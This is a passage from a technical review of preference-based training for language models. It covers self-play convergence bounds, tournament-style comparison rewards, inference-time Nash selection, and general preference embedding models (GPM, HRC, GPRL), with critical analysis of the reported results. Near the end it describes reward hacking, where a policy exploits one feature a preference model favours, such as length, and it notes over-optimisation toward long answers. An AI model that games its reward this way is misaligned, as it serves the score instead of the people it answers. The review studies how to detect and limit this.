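where π_1 is the starting policy and p̄ is the average of the T policies. If training starts from an equal mix, KL(q ‖ π_1) is at most log n. With the best step size, the exploitability of p̄ is then at most √(log n / (2T)). To bring this bound down to one percentage point takes about 5,500 rounds for three responses, 35,000 for a thousand, and 29 million for 10^2500.

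A language model doesn't start from an equal mix of responses, which can reduce the number of rounds needed. For an opponent that always gives the response y, KL(q ‖ π_1) is log(1/π_1(y)), so the bound depends on how unlikely y was under the starting model. If that model gives each of y's 500 tokens a probability of about one half, the bound falls from 29 million rounds to 1.7 million.

These counts understate the number of comparisons needed, because they assume that each round reveals the exact win rate of every response. Swamy and colleagues state their main self-play theorem for this "full feedback" and extend it in an appendix to learners that see only individual comparisons. With this limited feedback, the number of rounds grows with the number of responses rather than its logarithm. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) proves that about d/ε²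 rounds are enough to bring the final policies within ε of equilibrium when there are d possible actions, and that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. An earlier bound for the same setting grew with the fourth power of d. Even the new bound implies about 10 million rounds for 1,000 actions and an ε of 0.01, and far too many to run for 10^2500 unrelated responses. Language models can learn from far fewer comparisons only because their responses are related, which the theorem doesn't model. A verdict on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers.

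Some last-iterate guarantees depend instead on p_min, the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response. Tiapkin and colleagues prove convergence of the self-play policy gradient on a single prompt only above a minimum KL penalty that depends on p_min. With many prompts, their general bound requires the average of log²(1/p_min) to be finite, and one route to the faster rate requires the average of 1/p_min to be finite. For example, if the rarest token always has probability 10^−10, the rarest 500-token response has probability 10^−5000, so log²(1/p_min) is about 130 million and 1/p_min is 10^5000.

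The guarantees for the extragradient method EGPO depend on n itself, both through the step-size limit described earlier and through a factor of n² in the bound that Zhou and colleagues prove for the regularised duality gap.

### Comparing the sampled responses

K sampled responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Querying the judge in both orders, to cancel its order bias, doubles the number of calls.

| Responses | Pairs | Calls in both orders | Standard error of a 50% win rate |
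|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 50 points |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 19 points |
| 16 | 120 | 240 | 13 points |
| 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 | 6 points |

The last column assumes that a response is compared once with each of K − 1 independent draws from the current policy, and that each comparison results in a win or a loss. The standard error is then 0.5/√(K − 1).

This error comes partly from the randomness of the verdicts and partly from the random choice of opponents. In the three-response game, B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% and A beats C 80%. Against an equal mix of all three responses, a single outcome for C has a variance of 0.249, of which 0.167 comes from the verdicts and 0.082 from the choice of opponent. A judge that outputs a probability removes the first part, which cuts the standard error with seven opponents from 19 points to 11, but reducing the second part requires more opponents.

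Even 64 responses are too few to distinguish close competitors. C's win rate against the equal mix is 53.3% and B's is 50%. For that gap to be twice its standard error, each response would need about 1,800 independent opponents if each comparison gives a single verdict, or 680 if it gives the exact preference probability.

Training can tolerate this noise because the errors average out over many prompts and steps. A larger group makes each estimate more precise, but it doesn't use judge calls more efficiently, since the calls per response grow in proportion to K − 1 while the error shrinks only as 1/√(K − 1). It does reduce the number of responses that must be generated, because each response also serves as an opponent for all the others. This matters when a response is a long report that took dozens of web searches to write.

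SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, also saves generation by comparing each new run with a queue of 10 to 100 past runs. A single new run is then enough to estimate a win rate, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points for a queue of 10 and 5 points for a queue of 100. A language model would need a separate queue for each prompt, because a stored answer about tax law can't be usefully compared with a poem. Training may also return to a prompt only after a full pass through the dataset, and by then the stored answers would come from a much older policy.

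### Tournaments instead of all pairs

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, generates a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, so only differences in reward within the group affect training. Three papers from 2026 propose ways to measure those differences without comparing every pair of responses.

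Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, train agents to plan trips and write research reports. They argue that scoring each attempt separately stops working once the attempts are all fairly good, because the scores bunch together (between 0.8 and 0.9, say) and repeated scoring of one attempt varies about as much as the scores of different attempts. They therefore have the judge compare attempts, in both orders, and test five tournament designs:

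- **Round-robin:** every attempt meets every other.
- **Anchor:** the model produces one attempt by always choosing the likeliest token, and the judge compares each of the others with it.
- **Seeded single elimination:** results against the anchor determine the seeds, the top seed meets the bottom seed, and losers drop out.
- **Double elimination:** the draw is random, and an attempt drops out after two losses.
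- **Swiss system:** there are about log₂ K rounds, and attempts with the same record meet each other.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs several knockout tournaments, each with a new random draw, and gives a response one point for every match it wins. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares each reasoning trace, as soon as the model finishes it, with the best, worst and median traces so far. In a group of eight, the second trace has one opponent, the third has two, and the remaining five have three each, for a total of 18 comparisons.

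The table counts each pair once. The last column shows the ArenaRL agent's average win rate against fixed reference answers on travel planning, after training with groups of eight responses.

| Design | Pairs for K = 8 | Pairs for K = 64 | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 28 | 2,016 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 126 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 126 | 30.2% |
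| Swiss system | 12 | 192 | 28.3% |
| Anchor | 7 | 63 | 27.8% |
| Three random knockouts | 21 | 189 | – |
| Three live opponents | 18 | 186 | – |

The starting model won 16.4%, so every design helped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded elimination is nearly as accurate as the round-robin with half as many comparisons. But a trained model's win rate measures only indirectly how accurately a tournament ranks attempts. With just 250 test queries, each win rate also has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain most of the differences between designs. Seeded elimination and the round-robin also differ more on individual tasks than they do overall. Seeded elimination scored 69.9% on searching for places, against 66.3% for the round-robin, but only 16.9% on planning routes, against 23.3%.

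Their explanation for the weakness of the random draws is plausible. In an unseeded knockout, the two best attempts may meet in the first round, and one unlucky verdict can eliminate a good attempt. An attempt that beats each of its seven rivals 70% of the time wins all three rounds only 34% of the time.

Larger groups helped more than the choice of tournament did. With seeded elimination, the win rate rose from 20.8% for groups of two to 32.5% for eight and 41.8% for sixteen. GRPO with separate scores reached 16.4%. That comparison favours ArenaRL because its judge read the agents' reasoning and tool use, while the separate scores covered only the final answer. Qwen3-Max was also both the training judge and one of the two evaluation judges.

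### Whether fewer comparisons save time

Yang and colleagues measured judge calls and training time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with eight responses per prompt, and scored it on Deep Research Bench. The first row gives the average for five methods that score each response separately.

| Reward | Calls per prompt | Hours | Score after epoch 1 | Score after epoch 2 |
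|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | 11.48 | 38.98 | 39.79 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.59 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 59.65 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 62.91 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 67.77 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 73.05 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

After the first pass through the data, the model trained with three knockouts scored 6.03 points higher than the one trained on all pairs, with 25% fewer calls and 23.5% less time. The model trained with four knockouts was level with the all-pairs model. After the second pass, the three-knockout model was 2.76 points behind the all-pairs model, and the four-knockout model was 4.47 points ahead of it.

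Scores don't rise steadily with the number of knockouts, as they should if extra knockouts only reduced noise in the rewards. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to an interaction between tournament design and the stage of training. However, each result comes from a single training run, so random differences between runs could explain the pattern equally well. The evidence that comparing responses works better than scoring them separately is stronger than the evidence that three knockouts work better than comparing all pairs. Comparisons did not win in every case, since GDPO, which scores responses separately, reached 50.71 after the second pass, slightly above all pairs.

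The number of calls also explains little of the training time. One knockout needs one call fewer than separate scoring but took 48 hours longer, while each additional knockout added only three to five hours. Yang and colleagues also tried having the judge pick two winners from each group of four. A tournament of eight then takes only three calls, although the judge has to compare four long reports in each call. Eight such tournaments (24 calls) gave the best score after the second pass, 55.09.

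Judge calls were not the bottleneck in *Reasoning Arena* either. Zhou and colleagues train on problems whose final answers a program can check. When all eight traces in a group are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and provide no learning signal for GRPO-style training. Only these groups are sent to the judge. With live opponents, they made up 43% of the total, which reduced the average to 7.7 judge calls per group.

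Training with live opponents averaged 53.9 on six mathematics, science and coding tests, compared with 53.5 for all pairs and 46.3 for the program's checks alone. The difference between the two tournaments is too small to favour either, since live opponents did 4.4 points better on one year's AIME mathematics contest and 3.1 points worse on another's. Both made training steps faster than the checks alone did, because the system no longer had to discard uninformative groups and generate new ones. Live opponents required fewer calls than all pairs, but cut the time per step by only 27%, compared with 41%. The model trained with live opponents wrote long traces, which take more time to generate.

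### How a cheaper tournament can erase a cycle

Designs that skip some comparisons usually rely on the assumption that the skipped ones follow a ranking. The three-response game has no ranking, so which response comes first depends on the design.

An anchor is a fixed opponent, so any of the three responses can come first, depending on which one is the anchor. In a knockout, one of the three gets a bye to the final. If the majority's choice always wins, the response with the bye comes first, whichever one it is. For example, if C has the bye, B beats A and then loses to C.

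Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to incomplete results has the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues use such a fit because raw win rates would depend on which opponents each trace was compared with. The model corrects for the strength of the opponents, but only by assuming that strengths are transitive. Suppose the judge compares C with B and A with C, but never A with B. The fit ranks A first and predicts that A beats B 97% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Leaving out a different pair puts B or C first.

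Self-play also gives each response a single score, but updates it as the policy changes, so using one score per response does not by itself erase a cycle. The scores become a problem when they depend on comparisons that nobody made.

Random draws reduce the problem. If each of the three responses is equally likely to get the bye, and verdicts follow the true probabilities, C wins the knockout 40% of the time, B 31% and A 30%. Their win rates against an equal mix follow the same order. Repeating the knockout with new draws, as in Tournament-GRPO, should therefore make the results less dependent on any one bracket than they are with fixed seeding. The points still differ from plain win rates, because a response that survives the first round faces opponents that are stronger than the policy's average response.

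ArenaRL discards more information when it turns results into rewards. The best attempt in a group gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. An attempt gets the same reward whether it beats the next one narrowly or by a wide margin, whereas the Nash policy depends on the size of each win.

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. Careful tests of AI judges found strict cycles in at most a few percent of triples, so these designs probably lose little on most prompts. But developers who use only a single knockout can't check whether the preferences contain cycles, because its K − 1 matches never form a closed loop that could reveal one.

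If the judge is reliable, a second stage would fix this without comparing every pair. Every response except the knockout winner has lost a match, so only the winner could beat all the others. The judge can then compare the winner with the responses it has not yet faced. For eight responses, the two stages take 7 + 4 = 11 comparisons instead of 28, and for 64 they take 63 + 57 = 120 instead of 2,016. If the winner beats the remaining responses, the Nash policy for the group always gives that response. If it loses to any of them, no response beats all the others, and the full table becomes worth collecting. However, this method finds only the best response, and self-play training needs a score for every response in the group.

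### Solving the game at inference time

Sampling also turns an impossible game into one small enough to solve exactly. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, a paper from September 2026, do this when a user asks a question, without retraining the model. Their method, Best-of-Nash, has four steps:

1. Draw K responses from the base model.
2. Have a preference model compare every pair.
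3. Solve a linear program for the probabilities π(y_j) that maximise v, subject to Σ_j π(y_j) · P(y_j ≻ y_i) ≥ v for every i.
4. Give the user a response drawn at random with those probabilities.

Here v is the mixture's win rate against its strongest opponent in the sample. Best-of-N sampling, a familiar alternative, returns the response with the highest reward.

The guarantee depends on two quantities. The first, ε, is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the base model. The second, C, measures coverage. It is the largest value that any policy π can give to the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over its own responses, where π_ref is the base model. The largest value comes from a policy that always gives the base model's rarest response, so C equals 1/p_min. If K is at least 4C · log(2/ε), then

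duality gap ≤ 3εC.

The duality gap is twice the exploitability and can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below p_min/3. If the base model has ten equally likely responses and ε is 0.01, then C is 10, the theorem requires at least 212 samples (many of them duplicates), and the bound on exploitability is 15 percentage points. With 64 samples and the same ε, the theorem applies only if C is at most about 3, so every possible response must have a probability of at least about one in three. The bound is therefore vacuous for a real language model.

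Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case, where the gap is at least εC/(2√2). This is because a small average error can hide a large error on one important pair. With ten equally likely responses, an ε of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 7 percentage points on one pair and no error anywhere else. If that pair decides which response is best, the mistake can't be detected from the preference model's output. When preferences follow a reward, the corresponding optimal bound grows only with the square root of coverage, and it uses the coverage of one comparison policy rather than the worst case over all policies.

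A symmetry argument gives a more useful guarantee, at least when the preference model is used to judge which response wins. Suppose we draw K + 1 responses from the base model, set one aside at random, and solve the game for the other K. If each game has a unique equilibrium, the response set aside can beat this solution only if it has positive probability in the equilibrium of all K + 1. So the chance that a new response from the base model beats the solution is at most the average number of responses with positive probability in that larger equilibrium, divided by K + 1. With K = 64, this bound is 1.5% if one response usually beats all the others, and 4.6% if the equilibrium usually mixes three.

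In the main experiments, Hosseini and colleagues drew 64 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used another model of the same size to compare them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged the chosen responses against reference answers for 100 prompts from each dataset. Nash Mirror Descent replaces the linear program with repeated exponential-weights steps.

| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
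|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

On the summaries, Best-of-Nash roughly matched the model trained with DPO, and it did almost as well with a preference model one-twentieth the size. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the gains over the base model are clear, but the results don't establish which of the two Nash methods is better. Any sensible way of choosing among 64 responses should beat a single draw, so the gains don't show how much the equilibrium contributes.

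Each question requires 64 generations and 2,016 comparisons. Solving the linear program adds time proportional to about K^3.5, which grew quickly in the tests, while Nash Mirror Descent's running time stayed nearly flat. Neither method reduces the number of comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues suggest comparing only selected pairs. An embedding model would still compare every pair, but it would process each response only once, so it would run 64 times instead of 2,016.

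## Can a model score every pair after reading each response once?

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (ICML 2025) presents the General Preference embedding Model (GPM), which reads each response once, gives it a short vector, and computes the preference between any two responses from their vectors. A reward model also reads each response once, but it gives each a single number and so cannot represent cyclic preferences, as GPM can. A pairwise model can represent them too, but it has to read every pair.

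With six numbers per vector, combining the vectors for all 2,016 pairs among 64 responses takes about 18,000 multiplications. A single pass of an 8-billion-parameter model over a 500-token response takes around 8 trillion operations, so the pairwise step adds negligible computation even though it grows quadratically with the number of responses.

### From two vectors to a preference

In the smallest version, response i gets two numbers, (a_i, b_i). The log-odds that i beats j are

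L(i, j) = λ · (a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j),

where λ is a positive scale, and P(i ≻ j) = σ(L(i, j)). Swapping i and j reverses the sign, a property that mathematicians call skew-symmetry. The two probabilities for a pair therefore always sum to 1, a response ties with itself, and the order of the responses has no effect. A pairwise model needs two runs and an average to achieve the same.

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every vector has the form (r_i, c), with the same nonzero constant c. Then L(i, j) = λc · (r_i − r_j), a scaled difference of rewards. Cycles become possible when the second number can also vary.

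For vectors of length 1, the expression in brackets is the sine of the angle from i to j, measured anticlockwise. Response i beats every response less than 180° ahead of it and loses to the rest, so three vectors 120° apart form a cycle. The sine of 120° is 0.866, so the log-odds of each win are 0.866λ, and λ = 2.54 gives win rates of 90%. The model can also fit cycles with unequal win rates. The three-response game from earlier sections, with win rates of 90%, 90% and 80%, requires angles of about 108°, 108° and 143° and a λ of 2.32.

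Economists used the same mathematics before language models. Peter Fishburn, who also developed maximal lotteries, studied skew-symmetric utility in the early 1980s as a way to allow intransitive preferences.

The full GPM uses several pairs of numbers. Each pair defines a plane with its own scale λ_l, and the log-odds are the sum of the planes' contributions. A small output layer turns the language model's final hidden state into the vector containing these pairs and rescales it to length 1. Another layer, the scale gate, computes the scales from the prompt alone, so a plane can count more for some prompts than for others. Developers train the whole model on ordinary comparisons with the cross-entropy loss. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* suggests that planes may come to represent aspects such as helpfulness, correctness or style, but the loss doesn't require this.

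The fixed length is a slight limitation because, with only one plane, GPM can approximate Bradley–Terry but not match it exactly. For example, if three responses are spaced 10° apart and λ is 5.76, the log-odds are 1 between neighbours but 1.97 between the two ends, instead of the 2 that Bradley–Terry would give.

### How many numbers a table of preferences needs

According to the expressiveness theorem, vectors of 2n numbers can reproduce any table of log-odds among n responses. In the proof, each response's vector contains its row of the table, with every entry halved, and another n numbers that mark which response it is. A second theorem reduces the requirement to n numbers when n is even. The minimum is the table's rank, which is always even because the table is skew-symmetric. Two numbers per vector are therefore enough for any three responses, and eight for any nine, if the vectors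 can have any magnitude.

The experiments use two to eight numbers per response. With eight numbers each, 64 responses have 512 values in total, but the table of their pairwise preferences has 2,016 free entries. A small GPM can therefore represent some cycles but not arbitrary preferences, and it works well only if real preferences have a simple structure.

The theorem also doesn't show that a language model can learn the right vectors. Someone constructing vectors for a known table can use all its comparisons, but GPM must compute each vector from only the prompt and one response. It therefore loses whatever pairwise models gain on reasoning by reading the two responses together. An 8-billion-parameter GPM scored slightly below a Bradley–Terry model on reasoning at all four vector sizes that *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports.

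### Constructed cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tests GPM on preference cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The method finds three responses to a prompt where, for example, A is rated above B on honesty, B above C on helpfulness, and C above A on honesty. It then labels A as preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Four such datasets use different combinations of criteria and contain 216 to 363 examples each.

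GPM predicted 100% of the preferences on all four. Any ranking gets at most two of a cycle's three pairs right, or 66.7%. The Bradley–Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. The paper likens these scores to random guessing, but three of them are close to the maximum for a ranking.

The result shows that GPM can store cycles that a reward cannot. It is weaker evidence that GPM can recognise new ones, because the test used different comparisons from the training dataset rather than new prompts, and GPM had trained for 50 passes through the data. It is also little evidence of how people judge, since the criterion changes from one comparison to the next and no annotator expressed the cycle.

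An appendix presents two UltraFeedback examples as preference cycles that occur even when the criteria stay the same. In both, one of the three claimed preferences contradicts most of the ratings. In the one about an arts centre in Mississippi, "some evaluators" are said to prefer response B to response C, but C is rated higher on three of the four criteria.

### Accuracy on ordinary comparisons

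On RewardBench, GPM's best average was 7.44 points above Bradley–Terry's with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 1.34 points above with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Huang, Li and colleagues later retrained both kinds of model for *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) and found a much smaller gain for Gemma.

| Base model | Study | Bradley–Terry | GPM, 2 numbers | GPM, 4 numbers | GPM, 6 numbers | GPM, 8 numbers |
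|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 74.85 | 80.33 | 80.43 | 82.29 | 81.00 |
| Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 80.79 | – | – |
| Llama 8B | *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.60 | 91.86 | 91.90 |
| Llama 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.08 | – | – |

The two studies report similar scores for GPM, but the 2-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model scored almost five points higher after retraining. Most of the original 7.44-point gain therefore seems to come from a weak baseline. The best vector size differs between the base models, and choosing it by benchmark score makes GPM look slightly better than it would on new data.

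Huang and colleagues found almost no difference between GPM and Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark that asks for the best of four responses. The better of two GPM sizes scored 56.40% with Gemma, against 55.93% for Bradley–Terry, and the two models were within 0.02 points with Llama. Even if the data contained no cycles, the extra numbers could produce a small gain on either benchmark by making the model easier to train.

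### Training a policy on log-odds

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also introduces a training method, General Preference Optimization (GPO). In each round, the current policy π_t produces K responses to a prompt, and each response gets its average log-odds against all K:

L̂(i) = (1/K) · Σ_j L(i, j).

Since L is linear in the second vector, this average equals the log-odds of response i against the average of the K vectors, so computing all K scores takes only K vector products. This shortcut doesn't work for average win rates, because the logistic function is nonlinear.

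GPO then takes the exponential-weights step from earlier sections, with log-odds in place of win rates:

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η · L̂(y) − log Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities to a total of 1. GPO fits this equation with a squared error but replaces log Z with zero:

(log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · L̂(y))².

This is SPPO's loss with the win rate minus one half replaced by L̂(y). GPO drops log Z because all scores are close to zero near the equilibrium. Away from the equilibrium, the resulting error can be larger than SPPO's, because log-odds vary more than win rates. In the three-response game, starting from an equal mix with η = 3, GPO's targets imply probabilities that add up to 123%, compared with 100.3% for SPPO's.

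The convergence theorem applies to the average of the policies, as do the theorems for other plain self-play methods. If all log-odds lie between −ρ and ρ and η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the duality gap in log-odds shrinks at the same rate. Applying Hoeffding's lemma as in the previous section also gives a constant. After T rounds from an equal mix of n responses, no opponent has average log-odds above ρ√(2 log n / T) against the average policy. The theorem assumes that the network fits every update exactly, with the true Z. It has little bearing on the experiments, which ran for three rounds. Even in the three-response game, the bound after three rounds is 1.9, not far below the game's largest log-odds of 2.2.

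### A different game

Replacing probabilities with log-odds changes which policy is best. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. Maximising log-odds therefore gives much more weight to near-certain wins.

In a cycle of three, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the payoff between the other two. In the three-response game, B beats A and C beats B with log-odds of log 9 = 2.197, and A beats C with log-odds of log 4 = 1.386. The equilibrium becomes:

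| Payoff | A | B | C | Worst win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.364 | 50.0% |
| Log-odds | 0.380 | 0.240 | 0.380 | 48.2% |

The log-odds policy has average log-odds of zero against every response, but a policy that always answers A beats it 51.8% of the time, and one that always answers C beats it 48.2%.

The gap grows when one preference in the cycle is much stronger than the other two. If B beats A 99.9% of the time, but C beats B and A beats C only 60% of the time each, the log-odds policy answers C 89% of the time, while the Nash policy does so 71% of the time. The log-odds policy's worst win rate is then 43.7%.

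The two games have the same solution whenever one response beats all the others. Otherwise, the log-odds solution is no longer guaranteed to win at least half of all comparisons, and it depends more on how accurately the model estimates extreme preferences. GPM's fixed vector length limits both problems because it keeps every log-odds value from exceeding the largest λ_l.

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a response's average log-odds of beating the opponent equal its reward minus the opponent's average reward. GPO with a Bradley–Terry model is therefore ordinary reward training done in rounds.

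### Longer answers and higher win rates

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GPO and with SPPO, using preferences from either GPM or a Bradley–Terry reward. GPT-4-Turbo compares the answers with reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Each cell below gives the results after three rounds, with Bradley–Terry first and GPM second.

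| Preference model | Training | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SPPO | 42.1 / 45.6 | 40.0 / 36.1 | 2,136 / 2,498 |
| 2B | GPO | 44.2 / 48.3 | 42.2 / 37.7 | 2,151 / 2,582 |
| 8B | SPPO | 40.9 / 41.6 | 42.6 / 39.5 | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8B | GPO | 38.6 / 41.5 | 40.4 / 39.0 | 1,969 / 3,249 |

GPM has a higher raw win rate than Bradley–Terry in every round and setting. On the length-controlled measure, the results are mixed after one round, and Bradley–Terry leads in all eight comparisons after that. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead, GPM leads in one of those eight.

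One explanation in the paper is that GPM may give higher scores to answers that cover several aspects of a request. The judge's bias towards length also explains this pattern. The most extreme case looks like over-optimisation. When answers from the policy trained with the 8B GPM and GPO reached 3,249 tokens, its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell to 7.54, below the starting model's 8.03. The matching Bradley–Terry run scored 8.26.

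A variant of GPO divides the change in log-probability by the response's length. After one round with this variant, the two preference models were almost equal, at 45.55% for GPM and 45.51% for Bradley–Terry, though GPM's answers were still 8% longer.

### A clear winner above a cycle

Huang and colleagues argue that GPM entangles ranking with cyclicity. For example, three flawed answers might form a cycle while a fourth answer beats them all. If the vectors for the three are equally long and 120° apart in one plane, they add up to zero. GPM's log-odds are linear in each vector, so the fourth answer's log-odds against the three also add up to zero, and GPM cannot predict that it beats all three. The same holds for unequal cycles of three if the sum is suitably weighted.

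A second plane solves this case. One plane represents the cycle, and in the other the three flawed answers share a vector that makes them all lose to the fourth. Huang and colleagues claim that for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle that can't be represented together with a dominant response. Their proof puts the same circle of vectors in every plane, but those preferences would fit in a single plane, leaving the others free to represent a dominant response. The claim holds for cycles that need every plane and have some mixture whose average vector is zero, because the argument about sums then applies again. Even for those cycles, adding one more plane would allow a dominant response.

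Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model adds an ordinary reward to GPM's log-odds:

L(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + Σ_l λ_l · (a_il · b_jl − b_il · a_jl).

A response with a large enough reward beats all the others, whatever cycles exist among them. The design follows a theorem from game theory that any table of log-odds can be split into a ranking and a remainder with no ranking in it. Each response's reward is its average log-odds against all responses. In the three-response game, the rewards are −0.27 for A, 0 for B and 0.27 for C. Subtracting the differences between these rewards from the log-odds leaves the same value, 1.93, for B over A, C over B and A over C, so the remainder is an even cycle.

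A reward is a plane with one number held constant, so a GPM with one more plane and free vector lengths can represent everything HRC can. Any advantage of HRC must come from easier learning. The split between the reward and the cyclic part is also less clean in practice than in the theorem. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if its vectors average to zero, but in a trained HRC model these unit vectors averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may capture some of the ranking.

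One experiment used synthetic data with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beats all three. GPM with four numbers and HRC both learned the dominant response first and the cycle later, but HRC learned faster and ended with higher accuracy. GPM with two numbers failed to learn the cycle.

On RewardBench 2, the better of two HRC sizes beat the best alternative by 1.23 points with Gemma (57.63%) and by 0.85 points with Llama (70.95%). These gains are small compared with the effect of other design choices. Removing the fixed vector length from the larger Llama version raised its score from 70.67% to 71.25%, above every complete HRC model. Huang and colleagues emphasize the benchmark's Ties category, which contains questions with several equally good answers. Scores in that category are all multiples of 1/102, so HRC's lead of 0.98 points amounts to one question.

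### Starting with the ranking

HRC's separate ranking and cyclic parts can also be weighted differently over the course of training. Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO) runs SPPO but, in round t, multiplies the ranking part of the log-odds by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The policy should therefore learn general quality first and finer trade-offs later. Huang and colleagues prove that the average policy still approaches the equilibrium of the full game at a rate of 1/√T, because both multipliers approach 1.

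With three rounds, it fades only partly. The weight of the cyclic part is 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the weight of the ranking part never drops below 1.58. The table shows the results after three rounds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy.

| Preference model | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
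| None | Starting policy | 33.1 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
| 2B | Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.1 | 40.9 | 8.08 |
| 2B | GPM, SPPO | 40.3 | 42.1 | 7.70 |
| 2B | HRC, SPPO | 43.0 | 43.6 | 8.11 |
| 2B | HRC, DSPPO | 44.8 | 46.8 | 8.24 |
| 8B | Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.6 | 43.7 | 7.99 |
| 8B | GPM, SPPO | 41.1 | 41.2 | 7.55 |
| 8B | HRC, SPPO | 40.6 | 44.6 | 8.21 |
| 8B | HRC, DSPPO | 41.9 | 44.7 | 7.86 |

HRC with DSPPO is clearly ahead when the preference model is small. With the larger model, the AlpacaEval scores span only 1.3 points, less than the standard error of about 1.7 points for a win rate near 40% on 805 prompts. DSPPO's MT-Bench score is also below the starting policy's. GPM's length-controlled win rates are slightly higher than Bradley–Terry's here but were lower in the original experiments, so it is still unclear from the two studies which is better.

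Reversing the schedule so that the cyclic part comes first lowered the AlpacaEval score with the larger preference model from 41.9% to 38.7%. Constant weights gave 40.6%. Huang and colleagues take this as support for learning the ranking first, but a simpler explanation fits equally well: the ranking part provides most of the useful signal. A run without the cyclic part would separate the two explanations, but they don't report one.

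They also used the small preference models to train a stronger policy, Gemma-2-9B. HRC with DSPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.2%, compared with 48.8% for Bradley–Terry with SPPO. The two setups differ in both the preference model and the schedule.

### Keeping the planes separate

Another successor to GPM, *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (GPRL; Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), combines a frozen GPM with GRPO, which scores each response relative to a group. For each of eight responses to a prompt, GPRL computes a separate average score in each plane against the other seven. It standardises the scores within each plane, so that no plane dominates merely because its scores vary more, and then adds them up with the weights λ_l.

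GPRL also tracks each plane's share of the variation between responses. If the shares move too far from their initial values, a controller reduces the weight of the planes whose shares have grown and strengthens the KL penalty. This is meant to catch reward hacking, where a policy exploits one feature that the preference model scores highly, such as length.

Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with answers averaging 1,600 tokens. GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size reached 41.9%, with answers averaging 1,893 tokens. GPRL also led on MT-Bench, by 8.33 to 7.69. On the newer version of Arena-Hard, it led by 1.3% to 0.8%, a difference of two or three prompts out of 500.

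The ability to represent cycles probably explains little of this gain. A single plane can represent a cycle, yet GPRL with one plane scored 44.2%, only 2.3 points above the Bradley–Terry run. Most of the improvement came from adding the second and third planes. Standardising all planes together instead of separately lowered the score by about 4 points and lengthened the answers to 2,104 tokens. Switching off the controller lowered the score by 3.7 points after three passes through the data and by 8.7 after five. These results suggest that balancing several criteria helps, but separate rewards for each criterion might provide the same benefit. Umer and colleagues did not compare GPRL with that approach.

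Treating planes as criteria also has a theoretical weakness. If two planes have the same weight, certain rotations mix their numbers without changing any preference or any vector's length. The original and rotated versions fit the comparison data equally well, but GPRL would standardise different scores in each and could train a different policy. Umer and colleagues say the three planes roughly match contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity and safety against directness. They caution that the best number of planes depends on the training data, and that GPRL amplifies any bias the GPM already has.

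## Does training on general preferences give better language models?

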